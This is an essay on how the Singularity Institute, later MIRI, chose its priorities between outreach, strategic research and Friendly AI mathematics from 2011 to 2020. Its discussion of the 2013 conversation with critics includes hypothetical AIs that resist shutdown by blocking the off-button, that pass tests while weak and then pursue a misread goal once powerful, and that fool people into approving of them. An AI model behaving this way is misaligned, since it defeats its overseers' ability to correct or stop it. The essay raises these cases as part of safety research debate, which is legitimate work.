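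Muehlhauser counted Grace's study among the research meant to teach the staff something new, but he acknowledged that such research usually taught them little. The Institute had no quantitative way to measure the research's effects, so he relied on his own impressions and a few conversations. Attempts to test the staff's assumptions had either weakly confirmed them or taken only small steps toward a test. In one weak confirmation, the computer scientist Greg Morrisett agreed in an interview with a post about the limits of mathematical proof. His agreement was some evidence, but it would have been stronger if the Institute had picked the expert at random. Interviews about the future of computer chips and the state of automated mathematics had shifted the staff's views only slightly.

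He thought that people had already found most of the easy insights about machine superintelligence, and that these did not make it clear what to do. In future it might take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get a 2:1 update on one important variable. Such an update doubles the odds, so someone who thought a claim was 50% likely would move to 67%.

The choice between research and outreach gives some idea of what such an update is worth. Suppose the donor thinks the chance that a solution will be ready is equally likely to be 20% or 30%. Without a study, spending the whole budget on either project gains one percentage point on average. A study that revealed the true figure would raise the average gain to 1.1 points, so it would be worth at most about 9% of the budget. A study that gave only a 2:1 update would raise it to 1.03 points and be worth about 3%. If ten theses cost $2 million, they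 would pay for themselves only if they guided more than $60 million of spending.

The Institute spent roughly half a million dollars a year, so by this estimate it could not have justified the theses by their effect on its own budget. The case looks better for the whole field, especially now that charitable funding for AI safety runs to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also looks better when a project might do harm. For the project that could either raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by a point, even a 2:1 study would raise the expected gain from zero to a sixth of a point. The most valuable questions for a small group were therefore about whether a project would help or do harm, such as whether to accelerate brain emulation.

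Muehlhauser concluded that the Institute should mostly write up what it already knew and describe open questions for others to study. He and his Oxford colleagues had a large backlog of strategic research that they had finished but not explained, and explaining it would take less work than producing and explaining new results. An interview took a few hours of staff time, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short analysis and 10 to 60 for a long one. An interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had about 13,500 page views, while the page for Yudkowsky's paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion had about 3,500. These figures understate the paper's readership because they leave out PDF downloads, and page views don't show whether anybody learned something that changed a decision.

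He also planned to offer project ideas to graduate students, who asked for them far more often than professors did. This was a cheap way to get some of those ten theses, because universities would pay for most of the work. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had already written a dissertation on the importance of the far future, partly as a result of conversations at Oxford.

### Four lists of priorities

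The Singularity Institute had set priorities well before any of this research was available. In its August 2011 plan, it gave mostly practical reasons for every priority except research. The rationality community had been a critical source of money and talent, and Yudkowsky's books might reach the technical researchers the Institute needed. Better management would improve its dealings with donors. The Summit spread the message, had begun to make a profit, and sometimes led researchers to take up relevant problems. The plan mentions the philosopher David Chalmers, who spoke there and later produced work the Institute valued.

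Muehlhauser's lists were less about running an organisation. The last is a LessWrong series, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (Muehlhauser 2012), which covered only what donations to the Institute could buy and left other organisations to explain what they could do with donations.

| Document | Top choices | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, strategic plan, August 2011 | Public-facing research; outreach, education and fundraising; organisational effectiveness; the Summit | Research advances the mission and adds credibility; the other three bring in money, talent and better management |
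| Muehlhauser's list of open problems, December 2011 | Donating, for most people; research, for the few who can do it | A high earner who donates can do more good than a charity worker or researcher |
| Muehlhauser's online book, in progress from 2011 | Technical and strategic research; donating; persuading influential people | Safety research has to overtake capability research, and strategic research can guide the other actions |
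| *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, May and June 2012 | Nine proposals in no order of priority | Each is something the Institute could do with more money |

The December 2011 list advised people to donate, but Muehlhauser was unsure what the donations should pay for first. He asked whether more research would get done over the next ten years by starting at once, or by spending seven years on better thinking and fundraising and then hiring more and better researchers. A group that can do one unit of research a year now would finish ten units in ten years if it started at once. If it waited seven years, it would have to do more than 3.3 units a year in the remaining three to come out ahead, so its resources would need to grow by about 19% a year while it waited.

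That is fast but possible for a small organisation. But waiting is unwise if AI might come early. If it arrived after eight years, the group that waited would have had one year to do eight years' worth of research. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view that Friendly AI research is hard to divide among many people would also start at least some of it immediately, because a larger team could not make up all the lost time later.

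### The proposals of 2012 and their costs

Between May 25 and June 6, 2012, Muehlhauser posted proposals for a scholarly wiki, grants for academic papers, short primers, a list of open problems, a larger research community, strategic research, and a Friendly AI team. He also posted proposals to recruit young mathematicians and programmers and to make AGI researchers more aware of safety. The table shows five of the nine proposals. Readers welcomed the detail, and one wrote that the proposals made him much more tempted to donate, whichever of them the Institute chose.

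| Proposal | Cost | Claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki on AI risk | $462,000 over two years | A clearer case for concern, and easier research |
| Paper by an outside academic | $20,000 for the first one | Good research by a skilled academic |
| Short primer on a crucial topic | 80 hours of an author's time and $5,000 | Reaches people who won't read long or academic texts |
| List of open problems in Friendly AI | Months of Yudkowsky's time and about 150 hours of Muehlhauser's | Lets outsiders work on the parts that are safe to publish |
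| Friendly AI team | No total given | A stronger organisation and exceptional people, useful for any strategy |

*A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (Muehlhauser 2012) had the most detailed budget. It proposed more than 100 articles, including one on differential intellectual progress, written only by selected authors at about the level of *Scientific American*. Muehlhauser argued that getting a good picture of the subject required reading several books and hundreds of articles, then spending dozens of hours talking to the leading researchers, because much of their knowledge was in their heads or in private documents. In a wiki, readers who already accepted one part of the argument could go straight to the part they doubted.

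Muehlhauser estimated $384,000 for part-time remote researchers, $30,000 for the website, and $48,000 for 1,920 hours of staff time. He described the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months, but that would be over 8,000 hours; the 1,920 figure fits 80 hours a month. If he did mean 80 a week, staff time would cost about $208,000 at the same hourly rate and the whole wiki about $622,000, more than the Institute then spent in a year.

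Dai favored cheaper versions. He wanted the staff to write up their unpublished ideas as posts or papers, improve the existing LessWrong wiki, and help make AI risk a proper academic subject, perhaps by holding a conference. He had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to explain the basics of a subject at length and stop before reaching the interesting part, and he did not want the whole Institute to do the same. Muehlhauser replied that all of Dai's suggestions were already under way. By November the Institute had created or greatly expanded many articles on the LessWrong wiki in preparation for the more ambitious one. This work, which Dai had suggested, provided some of the benefit early and without a new website.

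Another reader pointed out that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive. The reader could not judge whether the wiki was the most useful thing to fund without a description of at least the top three alternatives. Muehlhauser answered that the staff always asked themselves that question, and promised to explain some alternatives over the following weeks.

The grant for an academic paper had already gone to the philosopher Rachael Briggs, to write an introduction to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice. She had to reduce about 200 pages of material to the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept. One commenter thought that a single paper by someone so well respected would get more attention from philosophers than dozens by other people. Another suggested a prize instead, which might attract good researchers the Institute had never heard of, and proposed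 spending $10,000 each on a prize and a grant to see which produced better work. This trial would have given the Institute some evidence about what its money bought, which was rare in these discussions. A third commenter thought the best result might be for Briggs to find that the theory didn't work, because the Institute could then stop spending years on it.

### A Friendly AI team and its recruits

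Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) contained the most ambitious proposal, although he did not think it obvious that the Institute should host such a team. He argued that preparing for one would be worthwhile even if the staff later decided against it, because the Institute would become larger and better run and would gain able people who cared about AI risk and could do other work.

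The argument is good for the bookkeeper, the donor database and the better website he also wanted. It is weaker for the recruits, because he described them in terms of one particular job. They would need about the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist, and they had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. He wanted people who would not take dangerous knowledge to Google or a hedge fund, since most of the work would concern AI designs that could do harm if handled carelessly.

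Muehlhauser admitted that the number of people on Earth who met all these conditions might be close to zero. One commenter put the number of Olympiad medallists at under 500 a year. If each of the other five qualities occurred independently in one medallist in ten, there would be a suitable recruit about once every 200 years. At one in three, there would be about two a year. Muehlhauser therefore planned to find people with the mathematical ability, which he thought hard to change, and train them in rationality and AI risk. The Institute would then give the most committed and trustworthy a three-month trial.

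Commenters disagreed about how useful the medals were as a filter. Paul Christiano, a silver medallist who worked with the Institute, said that most people at that level had no medal and that some medallists were below it. But he thought such contests gave fewer false positives than almost any other early sign of ability. Competition to recruit medallists also varied. One gold medallist said that nobody had contacted him in twenty years about work that needed mathematical talent, while a medallist in the equivalent programming contest heard regularly from finance and technology companies.

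Dai thought some of the criteria conflicted. A highly rational person would be uncertain about morality and ready to change their mind about AI risk, so the Institute might reject its best candidates for lacking commitment. He was also troubled that the team seemed to have room for only one philosopher. If nobody else was good at philosophy, nobody would catch that person's mistakes, and he thought that if the Institute couldn't recruit a second philosopher, it shouldn't build the team. This is a serious objection to selecting mainly for mathematics, since the Institute thought many of its problems were still philosophical.

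### Outreach to AGI researchers

A cheaper way to influence AI was to talk to the people building it. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (Muehlhauser 2012) proposed conversations and introductory papers for highly competent researchers doing work relevant to AGI, such as Shane Legg, Josh Tenenbaum and Henry Markram. It also proposed learning from earlier scientists who had acted on ethical concerns about their own research. In 2013 the Institute published a short history of such scientists by Kaj Sotala.

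Armstrong gave this kind of work a high priority. He doubted that Friendly AI would be ready in time and thought somebody should explore the alternatives, even if the Institute was right to prefer Friendly AI. In his experience, getting AGI researchers to admit there might be a safety problem was more than 90% of the challenge. He wanted to steer their projects toward oracles, partly because safety researchers could experiment with such systems.

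Nesov answered that researchers might conclude that the oracle guidelines had dealt with the danger, which could be worse than never having thought about it. The Institute would then find it harder to argue against building AGI at all. Outreach can therefore fail even when the audience agrees with the speaker. To detect this kind of failure, the Institute would have had to ask the researchers afterwards what they planned to do differently, rather than whether they now took safety seriously.

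Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed a wider range of options in "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", which the Institute published in 2013. While the paper was being written, Muehlhauser said it would collect the societal and technical responses suggested so far, to give the field some structure. Such a survey helps with ranking interventions because it shows what the Institute's own lists left out. The nine proposals of 2012 were all things one nonprofit could do, so they could include laws, treaties and rules for AI companies only as subjects of research.

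### No estimates of risk reduced per dollar

All four lists favour research or clearer writing about AI risk, and all depend on raising money, but they differ on nearly everything else. The Summit is a top priority in 2011 but is not among the nine proposals of 2012, by which time Muehlhauser wanted to make it more profitable and more directly useful for reducing AI risk. The online book emphasises persuading influential people, whereas the 2012 proposals concentrate on persuading researchers. Some of these differences come from the audience, since donors, mathematicians and members of the public have different things to offer.

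The Institute did not derive any of the lists from estimates of risk reduced per dollar. The 2011 plan gives reasons but no numbers for its priorities. The 2012 proposals improved on this by including prices for many of the things the Institute could buy, but they describe the benefits only in words.

Muehlhauser did not compare the projects by price, but a rough comparison is possible. At the rate he used for staff time, a primer would cost about $7,000. For the price of the wiki, the Institute could have commissioned 66 primers or 23 papers like Briggs's. A donor could ask whether the wiki was likely to do more good than 23 academic papers without knowing how much any of them reduced the risk of extinction. The wiki could easily have done more good, given how scattered the subject was. The Institute would also soon have run out of philosophers of Briggs's standing to write the papers.

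A donor also had to consider that Muehlhauser, who was giving the advice, ran the organisation that would receive most of the money, and that Karnofsky had just published his case against donating to it. One reader of the series doubted that the managers could make good use of more than about twice their current income. If so, the Institute could not have carried out all nine proposals even with a very generous donor, and it needed to decide which to drop.

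## The 2013 choice of mathematics over strategy and outreach

In April 2013 the Institute, by then called MIRI, announced in its strategy for the year that it would do less public outreach and put mathematical research on Friendly AI first. The staff had spent dozens of hours on the question since January and had consulted more than 20 outside advisers. They also had fewer other activities to run, because a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), now handled rationality training and Singularity University had acquired the Summit.

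### The reasons given in April

The staff doubted that more outreach would achieve much and thought others were better placed to do it. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had recently expanded its public work on AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do the same. Both had the prestige of a famous university, which the Institute lacked.

The Institute also gave expository research lower priority, for a similar reason. Thousands of people had read the introductory papers on its website, and staff sent copies to dozens of new contacts every month. But Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and Bostrom's book on superintelligence were forthcoming, so another basic introduction would add little. Less than a year earlier, Muehlhauser had asked donors to pay for a wiki and a series of primers.

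The staff still valued strategic research highly, provided it was good. Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had given it most of the first three months. It would nevertheless get only a minority of the research budget, for three reasons:

1. Good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytic ability, and newcomers could not easily catch up because hardly anyone had written the existing analysis down clearly.
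2. The Institute had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, and the Institute's workshops were becoming a meeting place for people who worked on it.
3. Mathematics won academic attention more easily. Strategic research crosses several disciplines and depends on assumptions that many academics reject, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk at all. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on the Institute's blog.

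The first and third reasons also explained why mathematics took priority over the philosophical questions in Friendly AI, such as how to extrapolate human values.

### The workshop of November 2012

An experiment in November 2012 had also encouraged the staff. Four researchers met for a week and found a partial way around a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because such a definition would let someone write a sentence that means "this sentence is not true".

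The four researchers replaced truth with probability. Let S be the sentence "this system gives S a probability below one half", and suppose the system knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives S less than one half, it knows that S is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives S one half or more, it knows that S is false and should give it 0. Either way, it contradicts itself. In the new logic, the system knows its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin, so it can give S exactly one half and remain unsure whether it has given S one half or very slightly less. Paul Christiano, one of the four, took this to mean that Tarski's problem came from demanding infinite precision.

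The researchers proved that suitable probabilities exist but did not show how to calculate them in practice. The Institute was interested in the result partly because it might help with the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an AI that relies on proof from trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

Later workshops would have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. The Institute could have held 92 of them for the $462,000 that Muehlhauser had wanted for the wiki, though the $5,000 presumably left out staff time. Workshops also let the staff find out cheaply which people and methods produced results, which they wanted to know before hiring anyone. One good week with four hand-picked researchers was a small sample, but the Institute was risking little money on it.

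### Comparative advantage and differential progress

None of the three reasons depends on whether a project advances safety more than capability. Gifted chip designers could give the same reasons for designing faster chips: the work is affordable, they are better at it than anyone else, and professors want to join in.

The Institute had already limited its choice to work it thought would reduce AI risk. The staff may therefore have used differential intellectual progress to make a shortlist, then picked whatever they could do best. That is a sensible way to choose if the options have about the same spillover, but if the spillover varies, the safety research that takes the fewest resources can be the wrong choice.

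In the invented example, safety research (60 units at 2 a year) finishes five years after capability research (100 units at 4 a year). Suppose a donor's money would add either 0.6 units a year of Friendly AI mathematics or 0.45 units a year of Friendly AI philosophy. Suppose also that each unit of mathematics adds 0.8 units to capability research, while the philosophy adds none.

| Purchase | Safety finishes | Capability finishes | Which is first |
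|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.1 years | 22.3 years | Capability |
| Philosophy | 24.5 years | 25 years | Safety |

The donor gets a third more safety research by choosing mathematics but still ends up with the wrong order. Mathematics would be good enough only if its spillover were below about 0.56 units. Nobody knew the real figures, but Wei Dai had already suggested they differed in this direction when he called metaethics "single use" and decision theory "dual use".

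Academic attention is the most doubtful of the three reasons from this point of view, because a result that mathematicians will work on whether or not they care about safety is also available to AI developers who don't.

### Wei Dai's objections

Muehlhauser had asked Dai for comments during the planning, but Dai was not persuaded. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, he concluded from the record of past attempts to solve philosophical problems that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the different problems it would face. In the discussion that followed in late summer 2013, he argued that work on Friendly AI therefore did little good at present, while its spillover shortened the time available for other plans.

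Muehlhauser replied that he had always thought Friendly AI extremely hard. He thought a nonprofit was unlikely to build it before the rest of the world built AGI, and equally unlikely to speed up AGI to any meaningful degree. If a nonprofit is too small to speed up AGI, there is less reason to worry about spillover from its research, but the benefits of that research are also limited. Muehlhauser argued that there would still be benefits, because an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would be better than one with 40. Dai did not accept this, since an almost-Friendly AI might be worse than an indifferent one. Muehlhauser agreed that this possibility needed more analysis, and thought that trying to build Friendly AI theory was the best way to learn how likely it was.

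He hoped that doing the mathematics would also answer other strategic questions: how hard Friendly AI was, what kind of researcher it needed, which parts outsiders could do, and which parts to keep secret. He compared this to starting a business, where the founders should do some analysis but learn certain things only by starting to build the product. He added that people who had not studied nanotechnology closely had feared self-replicating "grey goo" most, but a closer look at the physics had suggested that other dangers would be harder to avoid. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, Muehlhauser said very little, because they had only just begun.

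Dai was more worried about the people the workshops attracted. Somebody drawn in by an interesting problem might keep working on it after it turned out to help AGI in general, then publish papers that attracted others. He asked how the Institute would get everyone to stop if it later concluded that this work was harmful. Muehlhauser did not answer in writing, but proposed that Dai discuss it in person with him and Yudkowsky a few days later. The question is hard to answer because the Institute had chosen mathematics partly for its appeal to people with no interest in AI risk, and those people would have the least reason to stop.

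One participant defended the strategy as flexible. If a small team proved unable to build a Friendly AI, the Institute could pass the problems to academics, and it would already know some who were interested. Dai thought a large academic effort would almost certainly be unsafe, because careless developers could use its results before anyone had finished the safety work.

### Whether strategic research was hard to buy

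Dai also disputed how much work strategy writing required. He found it easy to write up his strategic thoughts as blog posts, and readers liked them. Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of those ideas. In meetings, the Institute's staff soon reached arguments they had known for five years or more but had never written down. By his standard, even Bostrom's book, which had taken years of work, might contain nothing new to insiders.

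Dai saw this as a reason to spend more, because outsiders could not build on or check private arguments, and so the Institute's strategy was going unreviewed. Muehlhauser shared the frustration but said that he had tried many remedies. In his view, paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them had mostly failed, because anyone who could do it well was busy with something else. Yudkowsky's time also had other good uses. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found the Institute, the most common answer was now Yudkowsky's online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

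Muehlhauser and Dai were partly talking about different things. Muehlhauser meant insights that would be new to the best-informed people, which were expensive to produce, while Dai wanted more arguments made public, even if a few insiders already knew them. Dai pointed out that the April strategy had questioned the value of more exposition, which fit badly with Muehlhauser's wish to get the private arguments written up. Muehlhauser explained that he had meant basic introductions, which many people could write, and he amended the text. The surviving version therefore expresses doubt only about expository work "of the kind we can easily purchase".

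Muehlhauser also agreed to try lower standards by posting some rough thoughts on intelligence amplification to see whether a useful debate followed. This restarted his strategy series on LessWrong. Participants later judged the experiment a failure, although one had found the post useful.

### Two cases for technical work

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of the Institute's strategy: Karnofsky, Stanford computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later became Anthropic's chief executive. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited transcript. MIRI (2014) published it with a summary of the disagreements, and all five participants had approved the summary.

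Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other that the Institute had a bad strategy, although he did not really know what it was doing or why. He wanted to know whether the Institute meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to produce knowledge for everyone, whether work on its technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was recruiting the right people.

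Yudkowsky argued that nobody else was working on Friendly AI and he did not expect that to change, so the Institute should gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and work through them. He had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its machine safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. It did not have to be the Institute's own, but its staff would have to care far more about safety than any AI developers he knew of.

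Muehlhauser agreed that somebody had to start making technical progress, but he gave more weight to other reasons. He expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to build the theory. Technical problems attracted exceptionally able people who could then help with strategy, and some workshop participants would join a reading group he was starting on the draft of Bostrom's book. Technical work got more attention from academics. Finally, other groups had taken over strategy, community-building and rationality training.

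Yudkowsky's argument becomes much weaker if developers can add safety to an AI late in its development. Most of Muehlhauser's argument would still hold in that case, but he would have had to reconsider if the workshops had attracted few strong researchers or taught the staff nothing about strategy.

### Safety from the ground up

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be part of an AI's design from the start. He argued that the more technical work safety researchers had done, the later in development their results could be added. Building safety in from the start would take the least technical work but the most persuasion, because developers would have to change their plans early. On this view, the Institute could make up for its lack of influence over developers by doing more research.

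Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put even a general vision system in a Friendly AI if Google had built it with statistical learning and nobody could follow exactly how it classified what it saw. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to include it if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs. He worried about parts that choose actions, and above all about parts that can change the AI's own code, where one mistake might permanently alter its purpose. So the disagreement was narrower than it had seemed, and mostly concerned the parts of an AI that control everything else.

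The disagreement over testing was wider. Yudkowsky accepted that 10,000 successful trials are good evidence about the next trial of the same kind, but he denied that the first use of a superintelligence would be of the same kind. He imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get them only by making people happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with tiny smiling faces.

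Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that confused happiness with smiles would understand the world too poorly to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know the difference, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. An AI that believes objects fall upward will keep failing until it corrects the belief, but failed predictions won't reveal that its goal is wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who expects greater competence to correct an AI's goals automatically. It does not show how often training would produce a wrong goal, which was the point Steinhardt and Amodei questioned.

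Amodei thought the central question was how easily people could see what an AI was doing. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He suggested that more understandable methods had replaced the old, opaque neural networks, but Steinhardt told him that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right about where AI was going, but the neural networks that came to dominate it are very hard to understand, and Yudkowsky feared that kind of opacity.

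They also predicted who would work on AI goals. Steinhardt expected companies to need ways of giving an AI goals that nobody could specify by hand, and mentioned programs that inferred drivers' preferences from their driving. Yudkowsky implied that nobody was working on the general problem and predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. Four years later, Amodei and Christiano were among the researchers who trained AI systems on human comparisons, the method that commercial chatbots came to use. Yudkowsky had been wrong about the incentive to work on the problem. His deeper objection, that a model of what people approve of also includes the ways to fool them into approving, still applies to the method.

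### A team, a field, and the risk of publication

Karnofsky thought that Friendly AI was too hard for "Eliezer and his like self-crafted team". He wanted a large, decentralised field of brilliant academics, comparable to string theory, and he expected more advanced AI tools to make the problem easier before anyone had to solve it. He therefore thought the Institute should persuade AI researchers that the problem was real. Muehlhauser called the doubt about a nonprofit team common and quite reasonable.

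Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about a public field if he could picture how everybody could come to know how to build a Friendly AI without anybody having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back, often with governments taking control. He and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind a safety concern, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

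Muehlhauser already spent much of his time trying to interest academics. He thought the more substantial disagreement was over whether people could solve most of the problem in public, given that somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build AGI. Yudkowsky added that only about a tenth of the work concerned the AI's goals, and that the rest was building AI to an unusually rigorous standard.

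If each unit of that rigorous work also counted as a full unit of capability research, the spillover would be 0.9. In the invented example, safety research would then have to grow by more than 43% to finish first, compared with just over 20% without spillover. Secrecy could reduce the spillover, as could a method too slow or demanding for careless developers to use. The April strategy had left out this comparison between safety and capability, although its writers evidently had it in mind.

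Yudkowsky also applied the idea of differential intellectual progress to other people's projects. Amodei recalled hearing him suggest that attempts to make science more honest might do harm by speeding up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that it was harder to make this case about scientific debate than about overall academic growth, which he now had mixed feelings about.

### How the Institute chose its problems

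Steinhardt had assumed that the Institute worked on the Löbian obstacle because an AI's designers would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said that it might have a simple solution, or never arise in the AI that people eventually built. He valued it because it was one of the few problems he could state precisely enough for others to work on, and because it gave them a way to start thinking about machines that reason about themselves. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but still thought he meant that the obstacle was real but minor.

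This made the programme riskier than the published reasons suggested. A precise problem is easy to give to a mathematician, but its precision is no evidence that solving it will make AI safer. The Institute was betting that the techniques would carry over to something more important. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the techniques might teach researchers nothing about self-reference, an outcome he considered sad but plausible.

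Steinhardt was more excited about how an AI could learn a goal that nobody had written down. He and Amodei also thought a clear description in English was enough, since academics are trained to formalise problems. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that. He expected to have to do 50% to 80% of the work on a problem before anyone outside would take it up.

They tried this out on a new problem. Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying AI that would pursue a goal but still let people switch it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that regularly checks an input and stops when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trying to stack blocks as high as possible could obey that rule and still put a hand in front of the button, because it would stack fewer blocks if somebody pressed it. Steinhardt then understood the difficulty but thought researchers should first solve simpler problems it depended on. The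 two experts had needed a long exchange to agree on what the problem was, so both had some evidence for their views about how to present one.

In January 2014 Steinhardt returned to the question of how to reach other researchers. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, he told Muehlhauser that differences of culture and communication were probably a bigger barrier than the length of the argument. He would begin with badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a piece along those lines, but some people were not keen on that framing.

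### Results of the workshops

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser assessed the first year's research. The Institute had held five more workshops, several of them on "logical omniscience", the unrealistic assumption in many theories that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Subject and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Probabilistic logic |
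| April 2013 | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | Many open problems; most progress on three |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Logical omniscience and self-reflective agents; slower progress than in April |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory; new test problems |
| November 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Same subjects as July |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Same subjects as July; seven technical reports |

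The 2013 workshops filled 55 places with 35 different researchers, some of whom attended more than once. First-time participants gave a median score of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come. The Institute received 227 serious applications for workshops and considered 60 applicants promising. It expected to hire two participants in early 2014. Nate Soares, who later became its executive director, learned enough mathematics to attend by using the Institute's list of recommended textbooks.

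Muehlhauser judged that the Institute had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years together, but it had not concentrated on such research before then. He added that if private work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012 than the whole Institute made in 2013. The increase in public research therefore reflects a change in publishing habits as well as the productivity of the workshops.

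Participants went on to produce less independent Friendly AI research than Muehlhauser had hoped. Nearly all were under 30, and only three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. The able researchers he wanted to work with often complained that the Institute's writing was too informal or took too much effort to understand.

He also found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For instance, computer scientists had studied "adjustable autonomy" before Yudkowsky considered how to stop an AI from acting independently too soon. This suggested that ordinary academics could work on Friendly AI problems without calling them that. But Muehlhauser had noticed that people who treated a problem purely as mathematics could work all day on something closely related and contribute nothing of value to Friendly AI. Much of the attention that mathematics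 easily attracted was therefore of little use to the Institute unless the researchers also came to care about safety.

### From the 2014 plan to 2020

In its plan for the rest of 2014, MIRI (2014) called its new focus "tested and validated" and ready to expand. It planned to reduce outreach further, do less strategic work after finishing a few projects, and try to raise $1.7 million, more than three times its 2011 spending. Other groups' outreach had begun to work, and AI researchers were now asking what technical problems they and their students could take on.

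The Institute also admitted in the plan that newcomers found it hard to contribute at the workshops. New research would come mainly from people who had followed the subject for a long time, and beginners would get tutorials. When recruiting conflicted with building a wider field, the Institute would generally favour recruiting. This moved away from Karnofsky's proposal and made cheap workshops less valuable as a way to get research from outsiders.

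The first year had tested whether a small group could find problems, attract people to them and prove theorems, but not whether the theorems would make any AI safer or how much they would help capability researchers. Dai and Karnofsky disagreed with the Institute about those last two questions, which nobody could have settled in a year, so neither had much reason to change his mind.

The mathematical work kept producing results, most notably logical induction in 2016. Soares considered it serious progress on two or perhaps three of the Institute's large open problems, and it came sooner than the staff had expected. In early 2017 the Institute nevertheless moved much of its effort to a new, mostly private line of research.

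The Institute gave up on that later programme in December 2020. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find practical foundations for a controllable AI that did not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the staff were scaling the work back and looking for approaches with better odds. The staff said they were not scaling back the older mathematical research. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singled out two theoretical projects from the work published that year: Cartesian Frames, a mathematical account of how to divide the world into an agent and its environment, and Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

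Soares was therefore not judging the 2013 choice in his statement. The 2017 move, six years before the turn to policy, is better evidence about that choice because it suggests that the Institute no longer thought the mathematics alone was its best hope, even after the work on logical induction.

The people may have mattered more than the theorems. Christiano, whose work on probabilistic logic had encouraged the Institute to hold more workshops, later helped invent training on human comparisons. The Institute can claim only limited credit for that method, because he was already interested in AI safety and the method does not use the probabilistic logic.
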